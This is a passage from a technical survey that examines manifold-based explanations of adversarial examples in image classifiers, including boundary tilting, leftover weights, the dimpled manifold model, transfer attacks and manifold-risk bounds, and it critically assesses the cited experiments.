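| One weight of 10 | 10.05 | 0.0995 | 99.0% |
| 3,000 weights of 0.2 | 11 | 0.091 | 99.2% |

Random noise is much less effective against the last of these classifiers. A random step of length L typically changes the score by about 0.2L, so noise would need a length of about 5 to have a fair chance of crossing the boundary.

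Tanay and Griffin call this mechanism boundary tilting. They proved that if the data have no variance in some direction, tilting the boundary along it by any angle short of 90 degrees changes no classification. If the variance is small, tilting changes few classifications. For normally distributed data with a millionth as much variance in the tilting direction as perpendicular to it, turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees reclassifies only 0.2% of the points.

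This proves that a boundary can tilt with little loss of accuracy, but not that training makes it tilt. To test whether training does, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that keep the boundary as far as possible from the training points, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits how closely an SVM fits its training data. They measured the angle between each SVM's weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest of seven levels of regularisation and about 83 with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. With less regularisation than that, the SVM fitted the training set almost perfectly but made more errors on new digits, and its weights shifted towards low-variance directions.

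However, the SVMs tilted to exploit faint variation in the training set, never along directions with no variation, where tilting cannot reduce the training error. An extreme case came from PCA whitening, a preprocessing step that rescales every direction to the same variance. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified it. The resulting SVM misclassified only 1.5% of the test digits, but a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it.

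Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but they had no experiment on deep networks to show it.

### Weights that training never changes

Neural networks differ from SVMs in that they start from random weights, and training may leave some of these as they were. A unit in a fully connected first layer computes w · x + b and applies its non-linear function to the result. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is a number times x for each training image x. One step of gradient descent with step size η is therefore

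w ← w − η · (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … ),

where the numbers c₁, c₂ and so on depend on the current errors. Every update is a combination of training images. If a direction is orthogonal to all of them, the update has no component in it, and the part of w in that direction keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. A pixel that is black in every training image is the simplest case, since its weight never receives an update. (In a convolutional layer the inputs to a filter are patches rather than whole images, so different directions count as unused.)

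Melamed and colleagues turned this into theorems about two-layer ReLU networks. They assumed that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace of dimension k, and that gradient descent trains only the first layer, from a standard random start. With high probability, the part of the gradient orthogonal to the data then has a length of at least

√(a(n − k) / 2n),

where a is the share of hidden units that are active for the image. If half the units are active, and k is 216 out of 3,072, this comes to about 0.48. The limit rises as the data occupy fewer dimensions.

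A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope could flatten out before the boundary, so a second theorem constructs one. The attacker takes the leftover part of each unit's weight vector, gives it a sign according to whether the unit raises or lowers the output, and adds these parts up. The resulting direction lies entirely outside the data subspace and is the same for every image, so it is a universal perturbation. The length required for each image is proportional to the network's output on that image. In a trained network, this output grows very slowly with n, because the loss almost stops changing once every training image is correctly classified by a wide margin. The length of an image with pixel values around 1 grows as √n, so in high dimensions the perturbation is small compared with the image.

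The second theorem guarantees little for networks of realistic size. Its proof requires the number of unused dimensions to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²n), where m is the number of hidden units. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, this allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard the requirement as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments used larger networks. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, then attacked 200 points. Starting the first layer from smaller random weights increased the distance to the boundary for attacks outside the data subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference for attacks within the subspace. We would expect this result if leftover weights cause the off-manifold errors.

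Regularisation is the other remedy, and it limits how much leftover weights can explain. L2 regularisation multiplies each leftover weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty, and nothing in the data pushes the weight back up. With the common values η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a leftover weight shrinks to about 2% of its starting value after 78,000 steps, or roughly 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Networks trained this way are still easy to fool, so something other than leftover random weights must make them respond to off-manifold changes.

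The assumption of flat data also matters, because on a curved manifold the normal directions change from point to point. A direction that is unused at one image may be in use at another, and training would then alter the weights along it. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) makes the stronger claim that, in this case, training itself bends the boundary towards the images.

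### Codimension and the volume around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, make a similar argument that doesn't depend on how a network trains. They treat each class as a manifold of dimension k. A robust classifier must be right everywhere within a distance ε of the manifold. This surrounding tube has all n dimensions of the input space, so a sample that covers the k-dimensional manifold well may cover almost none of the tube.

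They made this precise for adversarial training, which they model as learning the right label inside a ball of radius ε around each training point. Suppose the manifold is a flat square (k = 2) and the training points form a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover it. By their formula, the balls then fill at most π/n of the tube's volume, which is 31% in 10 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072. With k = 10 and n = 3,072, the share is below four parts in a trillion. For any fixed number of training points, the share approaches zero as the codimension grows.

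Small coverage leads to errors only if the classifier behaves arbitrarily outside the balls, and we cannot determine from the formula whether a network does. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore ran experiments on artificial data. They placed two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, in a plane and added coordinates that were zero for every point. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool as the number of added coordinates increased.

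Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an input the label of the closest training point, withstood the same adversarial examples almost perfectly at every codimension. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step orthogonal to all the data adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so the nearest one stays the nearest. High codimension therefore gives an attacker many directions to use but is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable, because the classifier must also respond to those directions, as the third premise requires.

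Adversarial training helped less than nearest neighbours on a second artificial dataset, which consisted of two parallel planes. With 450 training points, the adversarially trained network still made errors within the perturbation budget it was trained for, and it made more as the codimension grew. Training on 6,498 points helped, but the network was still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. The comparison was closer on MNIST. Nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, on attacks that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%, but those attacks were designed for the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled them, often by making the digit look like one from another class.

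Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of FGSM perturbations on the circles. At codimensions of 1, 10, 100 and 500, between 88% and 97% were within 10 degrees of the space of normal directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems. At codimension 500, only one of the 501 dimensions is tangent to the circle, so almost any random direction is within 10 degrees of the space of normal directions. At codimension 1 the result is informative, but the only normal direction there points straight toward or away from the other circle.

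### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

If unused directions cause the problem, adding more of them should make a network easier to fool. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) tested this on real images in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* by putting grey borders around MNIST digits, which adds pixels without adding information or changing the distance between any two images. A border three pixels wide raises n from 784 to 1,156. Widening the border reduced the size of the L2 change needed to fool a convolutional network, until that size levelled off. Robustness to L∞ attacks also fell.

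They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. As the images grow from 64 to 320 pixels a side, the ambient dimension rises from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rises only from 20.9 to 22.8. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolutions were more vulnerable to PGD attacks under the same L∞ bound.

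Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect for a linear classifier. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the L2 change needed to fool an SVM on 99% of the test set rose from 4.6 to 31, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The results probably differ because their SVM was regularised and had no random starting weights, so it responded very little in the directions that enlargement had added. Sharper photographs, by contrast, contain fine detail that a network can learn to use.

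The theory in the same paper also concerns two-layer ReLU networks, but it explains the attacks by something the network learns rather than by leftover weights. Haldar and colleagues assume that the data form clusters, each with its own small random offset in all n dimensions. The offsets carry no meaning, but every point in a cluster shares one, so training uses them to fit the labels. Similarly, a grey border pixel is the same in every image, so its weight acts as an extra bias, which an attacker can change by changing the pixel. They proved that off-manifold attacks exist for such networks at the end of training. If the offsets keep roughly the same total length, the upper limit on the L2 size of these attacks levels off as the gap g = n − k grows. The limit on their L∞ size falls roughly as √(log g / g), so a gap 100 times as large lowers it about eightfold, largely because a change of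 fixed length is smaller at each pixel when it is spread over more of them.

Haldar and colleagues argue that the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues describe become negligible if training continues long enough, because the learned part of the weights grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, while the leftover part stays fixed. They concede that real training always stops earlier. In their simulations, smaller starting weights and regularisation improved robustness only slightly. The two groups' results are compatible because smaller starting weights help when the data are exactly flat, as in the projected MNIST experiment, but not when the network has learned to rely on faint offsets.

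Experiments have not shown the gain in robustness that the off-manifold argument predicts from removing the unused directions, for example by applying PCA to the images. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), attributes the remaining vulnerability to slow learning. Suppose wing length separates most birds from most insects, but only the presence of a beak separates a hummingbird from a large insect. The beak feature varies much less than wing length, and gradient descent learns more slowly in directions of low variance. For linear models, the number of steps needed rises with the square of the ratio between the two standard deviations, so a feature that varies a tenth as much takes about 100 times as many steps. Training loss may be low long before the boundary has reached its best position. On this account, the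 network gives low-variance features too little weight, which is the opposite of the fault in boundary tilting.

The follow-up's results are striking but need a stronger test. A convolutional network given ordinary training for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 kept about 60% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, more than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. But the experiments used only PGD, and very long training drives the loss almost to zero, so gradient masking could explain the result. The gains also disappeared when the network contained batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each layer's activity.

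### Where the gradients of trained networks point

We can check the third premise on deep networks by measuring how much of the gradient points off the data manifold. Li and colleagues split the gradient at an image into a part tangent to the manifold and a part normal to it. Their "gradient leaking" hypothesis is that the normal part is much larger. Since nobody knows the true tangent directions, they substituted the main PCA directions of the whole dataset and calculated the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in them.

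In CIFAR-10, the 300 directions with the most variance hold 96.85% of the total. Only 4.0% of the gradient lay in those directions for an ordinary DenseNet, a deep convolutional network, and 5.6% for a Wide-ResNet. A random direction would have about 9.8% there, because they make up 300 of the 3,072 dimensions. Leftover random weights cannot explain why the networks' shares are lower, because such weights would not tilt the gradient toward low-variance directions. The low shares suggest that the networks have learned to use faint features.

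Changes in leaking during training support this reading. Leaking was severe before training and lowest after the first pass through the data, then increased again. Li and colleagues infer that a network first learns large-scale features and later finds small-scale ones that make it more accurate but less robust. The smallest adversarial perturbations were divided among the sets of PCA directions in almost the same proportions as the gradients, so the measurements also apply to real attacks.

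For a flat boundary, the distance is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the manifold, which is the square root of the tangent share. A share of 4% gives a cosine of 0.2, so the boundary would be a fifth as far away as it would be if the gradient had only its tangent part. If leaking causes vulnerability, reducing it should help. Li and colleagues projected the training images onto the top 300 directions, and in a second version also added strong random noise in the next ten directions. They left the test images unchanged.

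| Training of the DenseNet | Test error | Gradient share in the top 300 directions | Average gradient length | Average L2 size of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92% | 4.0% | 0.248 | 0.090 |
| Projected images | 11.71% | 71.3% | 0.075 | 0.256 |
| Projected images with noise | 16.53% | 94.2% | 0.060 | 0.308 |
| TRADES (a form of adversarial training) | 21.22% | 41.6% | 0.009 | 0.664 |

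The two projected versions fit the hypothesis, though their accuracy fell considerably. TRADES fits it less well. A larger share of its gradient points off the manifold, yet it withstands changes more than twice as large. Its gradient is also much shorter, so the gradient's length matters as well as its direction. Li and colleagues suggest that their account leaves out errors on the manifold itself, and that PCA only roughly approximates the true tangent directions. A flat subspace fitted to the whole dataset may well treat real texture as off-manifold.

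On ImageNet they compared four ordinary networks with four built to be robust. The top 400 PCA directions contained 1.1% to 2.1% of the gradient for the ordinary networks and about 15% for the two with large-scale adversarial training. Across all eight networks, the square root of this share predicted the average size of a successful attack slightly better than the length of the gradient did (R² of 0.94 against 0.90). But with the top 6,351 directions instead of 400, R² fell to 0.32. The sample is small, and the result depends heavily on how many directions are counted as part of the manifold.

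### Why robust models have interpretable gradients

Viewed as an image, an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise, but a robust network's gradient often traces the outline of the object. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offered an explanation based on boundary tilting, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt it should lie along the image manifold and look like a plausible change to the picture.

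Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made this idea exact. They call a model off-manifold robust if random noise normal to the manifold changes its output much less than unrestricted noise does. For small noise u, the output changes by about g · u, where g is the gradient. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖g‖² for unrestricted noise and σ²‖g_off‖² for its normal part, where g_off is the normal part of g. The ratio of the two,

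‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²,

is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. Off-manifold robustness and gradients that lie along the manifold are therefore the same property, at least for small noise. For larger noise, the equivalence depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

Robust training produces this property even though the usual methods penalise sensitivity in every direction equally. Srinivas and colleagues explain that training also minimises the ordinary loss on the images, which requires the output to vary along the manifold so that the network can tell the classes apart. That loss doesn't reward a response to off-manifold changes, so the penalty can reduce sensitivity to them without raising it. In their experiments, models were more robust off the manifold than on it after adversarial training, after randomised smoothing (which averages predictions over noisy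 copies of an image) and after a direct penalty on the gradient. The greater this difference, the more closely the models' gradients resembled those of generative models, which learn what real images look like. They also found that excessive robustness lowers accuracy.

Srinivas and colleagues also use a different manifold, the "signal manifold", which keeps only the pixels that carry information about the label. In a photograph of a bird, for example, the background can vary realistically in ways unrelated to the species. Such changes stay on the data manifold, but the best possible classifier would not respond to them. Srinivas and colleagues prove that this classifier's gradients lie on the signal manifold. The proof needs a probability for inputs off the data manifold, where natural images provide none, so they assume a noisy version of the data that covers the whole space. The distinction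 between signal and background disappears for some tasks. In MNIST the whole digit helps to predict the label and the background is blank, and in a dataset with many varied classes the background may be a clue to the label.

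## Whether training bends the boundary towards the images

If leftover weights or faint features cause the problem, the boundary ends up near the images as a side effect of training. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel argue that training itself pulls the boundary towards them. They picture the images as a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with two classes arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. They claim that the boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, just below the images of one class and just above those of the other, rather than cutting through the sheet in vertical walls between the classes. Every image is then a tiny vertical distance from the boundary, even if the nearest image of the other class is far away.

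### Clinging and dimpling

Before training, the boundary may pass well above part of the sheet. All the images in that part then get the same label, which is wrong for one of the two classes. Training pushes the boundary down at the wrongly classified images and does little at the others, so overall the boundary moves towards the sheet. Shamir and colleagues call this the clinging phase. In a slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow bumps that put it on the correct side of each image.

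A simple classifier with this shape is

f(x, z) = s · (z + h(x)),

where x is a position on the sheet, z is the height above it and the sign of f gives the class. Let h be ε at images of the first class and −ε at images of the second. The boundary then passes ε below the first class and ε above the second, and the score at each image has size sε. A confident score with shallow dimples therefore requires a steep vertical slope, s. Shamir and colleagues argue that training favours this combination because a gently bent boundary is easier to learn.

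That last step is doubtful. All the training images have z = 0, where the score is s · h(x). A classifier that ignores height and computes only s · h(x) has vertical walls, yet it gives each training image the same score as the dimpled classifier does. Both boundaries therefore cross the sheet between neighbouring classes along the same lines. Since dimples don't make the classes easier to separate, any preference for them must come from how gradient descent changes the weights.

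Simulations with small two-layer networks produced the predicted shape. Within the first few passes through the data, the boundary moved close to the manifold, which was a line in a plane or a flat sheet in a cube, and then bent to fit the labels. Shamir and colleagues also trained a network to tell the even-numbered CIFAR-10 classes from the odd-numbered ones. The average distance from 100 images to the boundary fell at first and then stayed roughly constant. This fits the two phases, but distance alone isn't enough to tell whether the boundary runs parallel to the manifold. Li and colleagues had found that the gradient pointed off the manifold least after the first pass, which is hard to reconcile with the boundary moving close to the manifold early in training, although they used other networks and a cruder approximation of the manifold.

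Another test used artificial data on known 128-dimensional surfaces in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A random step in that space is about 4.9 times as long as its on-manifold part. On two curved surfaces, the attack step was 33 and 18 times as long as its on-manifold part, so it was almost perpendicular to the surface. On a flat surface with two classes that a straight boundary could separate, the ratio was 1.0001, so the attack stayed almost entirely on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues expected this, since dimples would bring no advantage there. The result suggests that low-dimensional data alone do not produce off-manifold attacks, and that the curvature of the data or the arrangement of the classes also matters.

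### Attacks on and off an autoencoder's surface

For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a code of k numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. They changed the numbers in the code slightly, one at a time, and recorded how the decoded image changed. The k recorded changes span a flat approximation of the manifold near that image. They then ran PGD without restriction, with every step projected onto this flat space, and with every step projected onto the directions perpendicular to it.

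The classifiers were a small fully connected network for MNIST, a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only goldfish and white sharks. The next table gives the average L2 distance at which each attack succeeded. The last column gives √(n/k), the factor by which this distance would grow if the boundary were flat and the attack were confined to a random k-dimensional subspace.

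| Dataset | k | Unrestricted | Off-manifold | On-manifold | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Restricting the attack to off-manifold directions makes it hardly any longer, while restricting it to on-manifold directions makes it about four to six times as long. However, the last column indicates that most of this difference comes from the small number of on-manifold directions. The on-manifold attack was harder than an attack in a random subspace of the same size only on CIFAR-10. Even there, its measured length may be too high, because the on-manifold attack moved in steps ten times as long as the others and stopped at the first wrong answer. A single step on CIFAR-10 had a length of 1.2, so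 the attack could easily overshoot the boundary.

A second measurement has the same limitation. Shamir and colleagues projected ordinary PGD perturbations onto the flat space and found that the on-manifold part produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the scores on the three datasets. If the scores are roughly linear and the attack follows the gradient, these percentages should equal the on-manifold share of the perturbation's squared length. Calculated from the paper's length ratios, that share is about 7%, 3% and 3%, compared with 2%, 4% and 2% for a random direction. The results are consistent with both a boundary parallel to the manifold and one whose direction is largely unrelated to it.

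The autoencoder's surface may also be a poor substitute for the real manifold. The average image lay 2.1 from its decoded copy on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet. The last two distances are about 26 and 260 times as long as the attacks, so by this standard the original photographs are far off the manifold. The paper also lists squared errors. If these are averages per pixel value, they imply distances of only about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, though the last two are still longer than the attacks. The researchers computed the flat space at the decoded copy and applied it at the original image, which works only if the manifold has nearly the same direction at both. They concede that nobody knows how to find the manifold exactly.

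The surface does capture something meaningful, though. On-manifold attacks added a loop to the top of a 7 to make it a 9, and gave a plane the shape and colours of a bird. Off-manifold attacks added faint noise around the object.

Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos reviewing machine-learning papers, disagreed with the model in his review of the paper. He proposed a "stretchy feature model" instead and published code for replicating the experiments.

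### What the dimples would explain

Shamir and colleagues attribute the small size of adversarial perturbations to the steep slope perpendicular to the manifold. This explanation depends on the argument that training prefers steep slopes. Salvatore and colleagues explain the small perturbations geometrically, without assuming that the boundary moves towards the images. They argue that a network's region for each class has so many dimensions that it fills much of the space, so any input is close to it. The two accounts differ for inputs unlike any photograph, since Shamir and colleagues expect the boundary to follow the manifold only where there are images.

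The model could also explain why the change that makes a network classify a cat as guacamole doesn't look green and mushy. If the attack moves perpendicular to the direction of real guacamole pictures, the change need not resemble them, and a random perpendicular direction spreads tiny changes over all the pixels. But the paper's comparison of norms suggests a simpler cause for part of the effect. L∞ attacks such as FGSM change every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that hardly matter. This produces the familiar even noise, whereas L2 attacks concentrate on the object and its edges.

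Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples. The network must now classify both an image and its shifted copy correctly, so the boundary has to move farther from the manifold and bend more sharply between classes, which could reduce accuracy somewhat. As the dimples deepen, the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the manifold, and attacks begin to resemble the target class. Li and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since far more of the gradient lay in the main image directions after adversarial training. However, the same change would occur if training straightened a tilted boundary.

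An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is harder to explain. They trained a new network only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the wrong class the attack had aimed for, yet the network classified many ordinary test images correctly. Shamir and colleagues explain this by comparing the heights of the boundary and the images. Suppose the first network's boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves cats down by 2ε, where they are labelled "guacamole", and moves guacamole up by 2ε, where it is labelled "cat". The new boundary first clings to these shifted images, then bends back by ε to put them on the correct side for their new labels. It ends up ε below the original cats and ε above the original guacamole, as the first boundary did.

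This explanation works only if the new boundary clings to the shifted images first. A flat boundary at height zero would separate the shifted images with twice the margin, but ordinary test images would lie exactly on it. A vertical boundary that labels everything cat-shaped "guacamole" would also fit the training set, but would misclassify the test images. Because the explanation has to assume the clinging phase, the experiment isn't independent evidence for it. Ilyas and colleagues attribute their result to features in the perturbations that also help to classify natural images. *Discussion and Author Responses* accepts that high dimensionality can cause adversarial examples as well, and Shamir and colleagues say their explanation need not contradict the original one.

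### Transfer and the manifold attack model

Shamir and colleagues leave open the question of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They hope the shared image manifold will explain it, since every network trained on the same kind of images would have a boundary near that manifold. But two boundaries can both lie close to the manifold and still pass on opposite sides of an image.

Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), developed a more exact account, the manifold attack model. They write a two-class network as a product,

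f(x) = f_b(x) · φ(x), with φ(x) = (r − d(x)) / (r + d(x)).

The first factor, f_b, is positive near the images the network has learned to put in one class and negative near those of the other. The second factor, φ, depends on d(x), the distance from x to the manifold. It equals 1 on the manifold, falls to zero at a distance r, and is negative beyond r, so the network's answer flips there. If r is 0.3, for example, a point 0.4 from the manifold has φ = −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14.

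They prove that if two networks share φ and the target is accurate, every adversarial example made against the first at an image it has learned also fools the second. Small changes don't alter the sign of f_b, so any flip must come from φ, which the networks share. This holds even if the first network mislabels the image, which would explain an earlier finding that attacks on inaccurate substitute networks often transfer. However, the result depends mostly on the assumption that both networks flip at the same distance. Chen and Liu prove that with a different second factor, adversarial examples don't transfer under certain conditions.

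The manifold's curvature affects whether such examples are guaranteed to exist. Any smooth manifold of finite extent has a distance Δ within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. Sharp bends or close folds make Δ small. If r is less than both Δ and the attack budget, a step slightly longer than r along a normal direction always reaches a flipped region. If r is larger than Δ, the step may approach another fold before it gets far enough from the manifold. Chen and Liu suggest this is one reason transfer attacks succeed less often than other attacks on networks whose weights are secret. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so tight folds don't guarantee that an image is safe.

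The two models predict different boundaries. In the dimpled model, an upward step from an image of a cat makes the network more confident that it is a cat, and only a downward step fools the network. In Chen and Liu's model, the answer flips at distance r in every normal direction. Random noise lies almost entirely in normal directions, so noise only slightly longer than r should also fool the network, yet real networks withstand random noise many times as large as an adversarial change. The dimpled model, by contrast, has boundaries that are nearly flat around an image, which would give far fewer adversarial directions than Paiton and colleagues found.

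Chen and Liu prove that their formula can approximate the adversarial examples of any perfectly accurate classifier if d(x) measures the distance to some set, which need not be the manifold and may differ between networks. The transfer theorem therefore no longer applies. Their only experiment used two clusters on a plane in three dimensions. The network's score fell as points moved away from the plane, but Chen and Liu did not test whether the network's answer flipped.

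### Testing the boundary with random noise

In the doctoral thesis *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) tried to examine the boundary's shape without assuming a manifold. Bell adds random noise to an image many times and records how often the label stays the same. The image's 0.7-persistence is the noise level at which the share of noisy copies that keep the label first falls below 70%. Near a flat boundary, it would be about 1.9 times the image's distance to the boundary, whichever side the image is on.

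| Network | Natural images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single layer, strongest regularisation | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 512 channels | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

Adversarial examples were much less stable than natural images for the convolutional networks. They were more stable for the single-layer network, because fooling it took such large changes. These averages are weak evidence about the boundary's shape, since an attack that minimizes the change stops just past the boundary, where stability is low even if the boundary is flat.

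A better test is to measure persistence along the straight line from a photograph to its adversarial counterpart. Near a flat boundary, persistence would shrink steadily to zero and then recover at the same rate on the other side. For VGG16 and a photograph of a goldfinch, it dropped abruptly at the crossing and stayed low. Bell infers that the boundary curves around the adversarial region, which would then be something like a narrow cone. Noise moves an image in all directions at once, so even slight curvature in thousands of directions could produce this effect.

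Bell also estimated that lines between two natural images cross the boundary obliquely, while lines to adversarial examples cross it closer to a right angle. The dimpled model predicts this, because a path between two real images runs along the sheet and an attack runs across it. The persistence results fit the model less well. Bell describes high curvature or sharp corners as essential to the dimpled model, but Shamir and colleagues describe shallow dimples and gentle bending. A gently bent boundary should be nearly flat over the short distance of an attack, so it would not easily explain the abrupt drop.

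The thesis also directly tests whether gradients perpendicular to the manifold make a network vulnerable. It projects MNIST onto 28 PCA components, which gives a flat manifold that is known exactly, and trains a network with an added penalty on gradients that point off it. The penalty turned the gradients towards the manifold but made the network only slightly more robust to FGSM and PGD, while adversarial training helped far more. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so a network could satisfy it and still have a steep slope along the manifold.

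## Whether adversarial examples really leave the data manifold

Bell's projected version of MNIST had a known manifold, but for real photographs, researchers must approximate the manifold before they can test whether attacks leave it. A more basic difficulty is that almost any change to an image's pixels takes the image off the manifold, including changes that fool no network. This would be true even if researchers knew the manifold exactly, because a manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it has no volume.

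Random noise moves an image mostly off the manifold, provided the manifold is nearly flat over the length of the noise. On average, a share k/n of the noise's squared length lies along a k-dimensional manifold in n-dimensional pixel space. For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and k = 26 (the top of the range that Pope and colleagues estimated), the share is 0.8%, so noise of length 1 moves an image about 0.996 away from the manifold. Elbrächter, Alberti and Santacesaria (2025), in *MAD*, also describe noise in training images as small variation in off-manifold directions. A slightly grainy photograph is off the manifold too, yet networks usually classify it correctly.

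So lying off the manifold does not explain why a network misclassifies an adversarial example. A useful test needs a comparison. It could check whether the attack has a smaller on-manifold share than noise, whose share is k/n, or whether a network fails sooner off the manifold than on it when both attacks have the same length and the same number of directions to choose from.

### Stand-ins for the unknown manifold

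The simplest approximation of the data manifold is the span of a dataset's top PCA directions, which Li and colleagues used. This span is flat, so it cannot follow a curved manifold, and faint but real detail may fall outside it. A local version uses the span of the differences between an image and its nearest neighbours. It can follow a curve, but the neighbours are usually much farther from the image than the adversarial example is, so their span may miss the manifold's direction at the image.

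Autoencoders learn a curved surface, but their copies of photographs can lie farther from the originals than adversarial examples do, as happened in experiments by Shamir and colleagues. Generative models turn a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. The set of all their outputs serves as the manifold, but it may leave out real images and include impossible ones. Distances are also hard to compare, because a small change to the latent code can change many pixels a lot.

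Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, could provide a better approximation of the data manifold. *GeoEdit* (2026) uses one to estimate tangent directions by running the model on many slightly altered latent codes for an image and applying PCA to the results. The method is for image editing, but these directions could also separate the on-manifold part of an attack from the rest.

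Diffusion models can also mislead in other ways. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that when such a model added noise to an attacked CIFAR-10 or ImageNet image and then removed it, the denoised image was roughly four or five times as far from the clean image, in L2, as the attack budget allowed. The distance between an attacked image and its denoised copy would therefore mostly reflect the model's own changes. How well a model removes noise is also an imperfect measure of distance from the manifold. According to *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025), a model denoises new images on the manifold less precisely than training images it has memorised. A new image could therefore seem farther from the manifold than it is.

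Some researchers use the term much more loosely. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) approximates a projection onto the manifold by resizing the image or reducing its number of brightness levels. Both operations remove fine detail, whether or not real photographs contain it.

### Normal and in-manifold risk

*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a separate error rate for each kind of change. Adversarial risk, R_adv(ε), is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong after some change of L2 length up to ε. In-manifold risk, R_in(ε), counts only changes that end at another point on the manifold. Normal risk, R_nor(ε), counts only changes perpendicular to the manifold at the image. Neither in-manifold risk nor normal risk can exceed adversarial risk, which includes both kinds of change.

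In the other direction, they prove that

R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_nor(ε) + R_in(2ε) + N(ε),

where R_std is the ordinary error rate and N is an extra term, the nearby-normal risk. The bound holds if ε is less than the distance Δ within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold.

The proof starts from an image x and an adversarial example x′ within ε of it. Let x″ be the point on the manifold nearest to x′. Since x is also on the manifold, x″ is no farther from x′ than x is, so x″ lies within 2ε of x. If the classifier gets x″ wrong, x has an in-manifold error within 2ε. If it gets x″ right, the step from x″ to x′ is a normal perturbation that fools the classifier at x″. The extra term counts images where neither a normal perturbation nor an in-manifold perturbation of up to 2ε fools the classifier, but which have a neighbour like x″ where a normal perturbation does.

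Zhang and colleagues show with an example that the bound fails without this term. The manifold is a line segment of length 1 in a plane, and every point on it has the same label. The classifier is right everywhere on the segment, and its boundary runs at a height of 1 above and below it, except at n narrow dips, each 1/n² wide, where the height is only ε/2. If ε is 0.1 and n is 100, the dips cover 1% of the segment, so the normal risk is 1%, while the ordinary error rate and the in-manifold risk are zero. But neighbouring dips are less than 0.01 apart, so an attacker can reach one from any point by moving slightly sideways and about 0.05 up, which makes the adversarial risk 100%.

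As n grows, the normal risk approaches zero while the adversarial risk stays at 100%. The paper's abstract describes this as a case in which the normal and in-manifold risks are both zero, but the normal risk is always slightly above zero. If it were exactly zero, the adversarial risk would be zero too, because another result in the paper bounds R_adv(ε) by R_std + R_in(2ε) when R_nor(ε) is zero, and that sum is zero here. The example still shows that an experiment testing only the exact normal directions at each image could find 1% of images vulnerable when an attacker can succeed on all of them.

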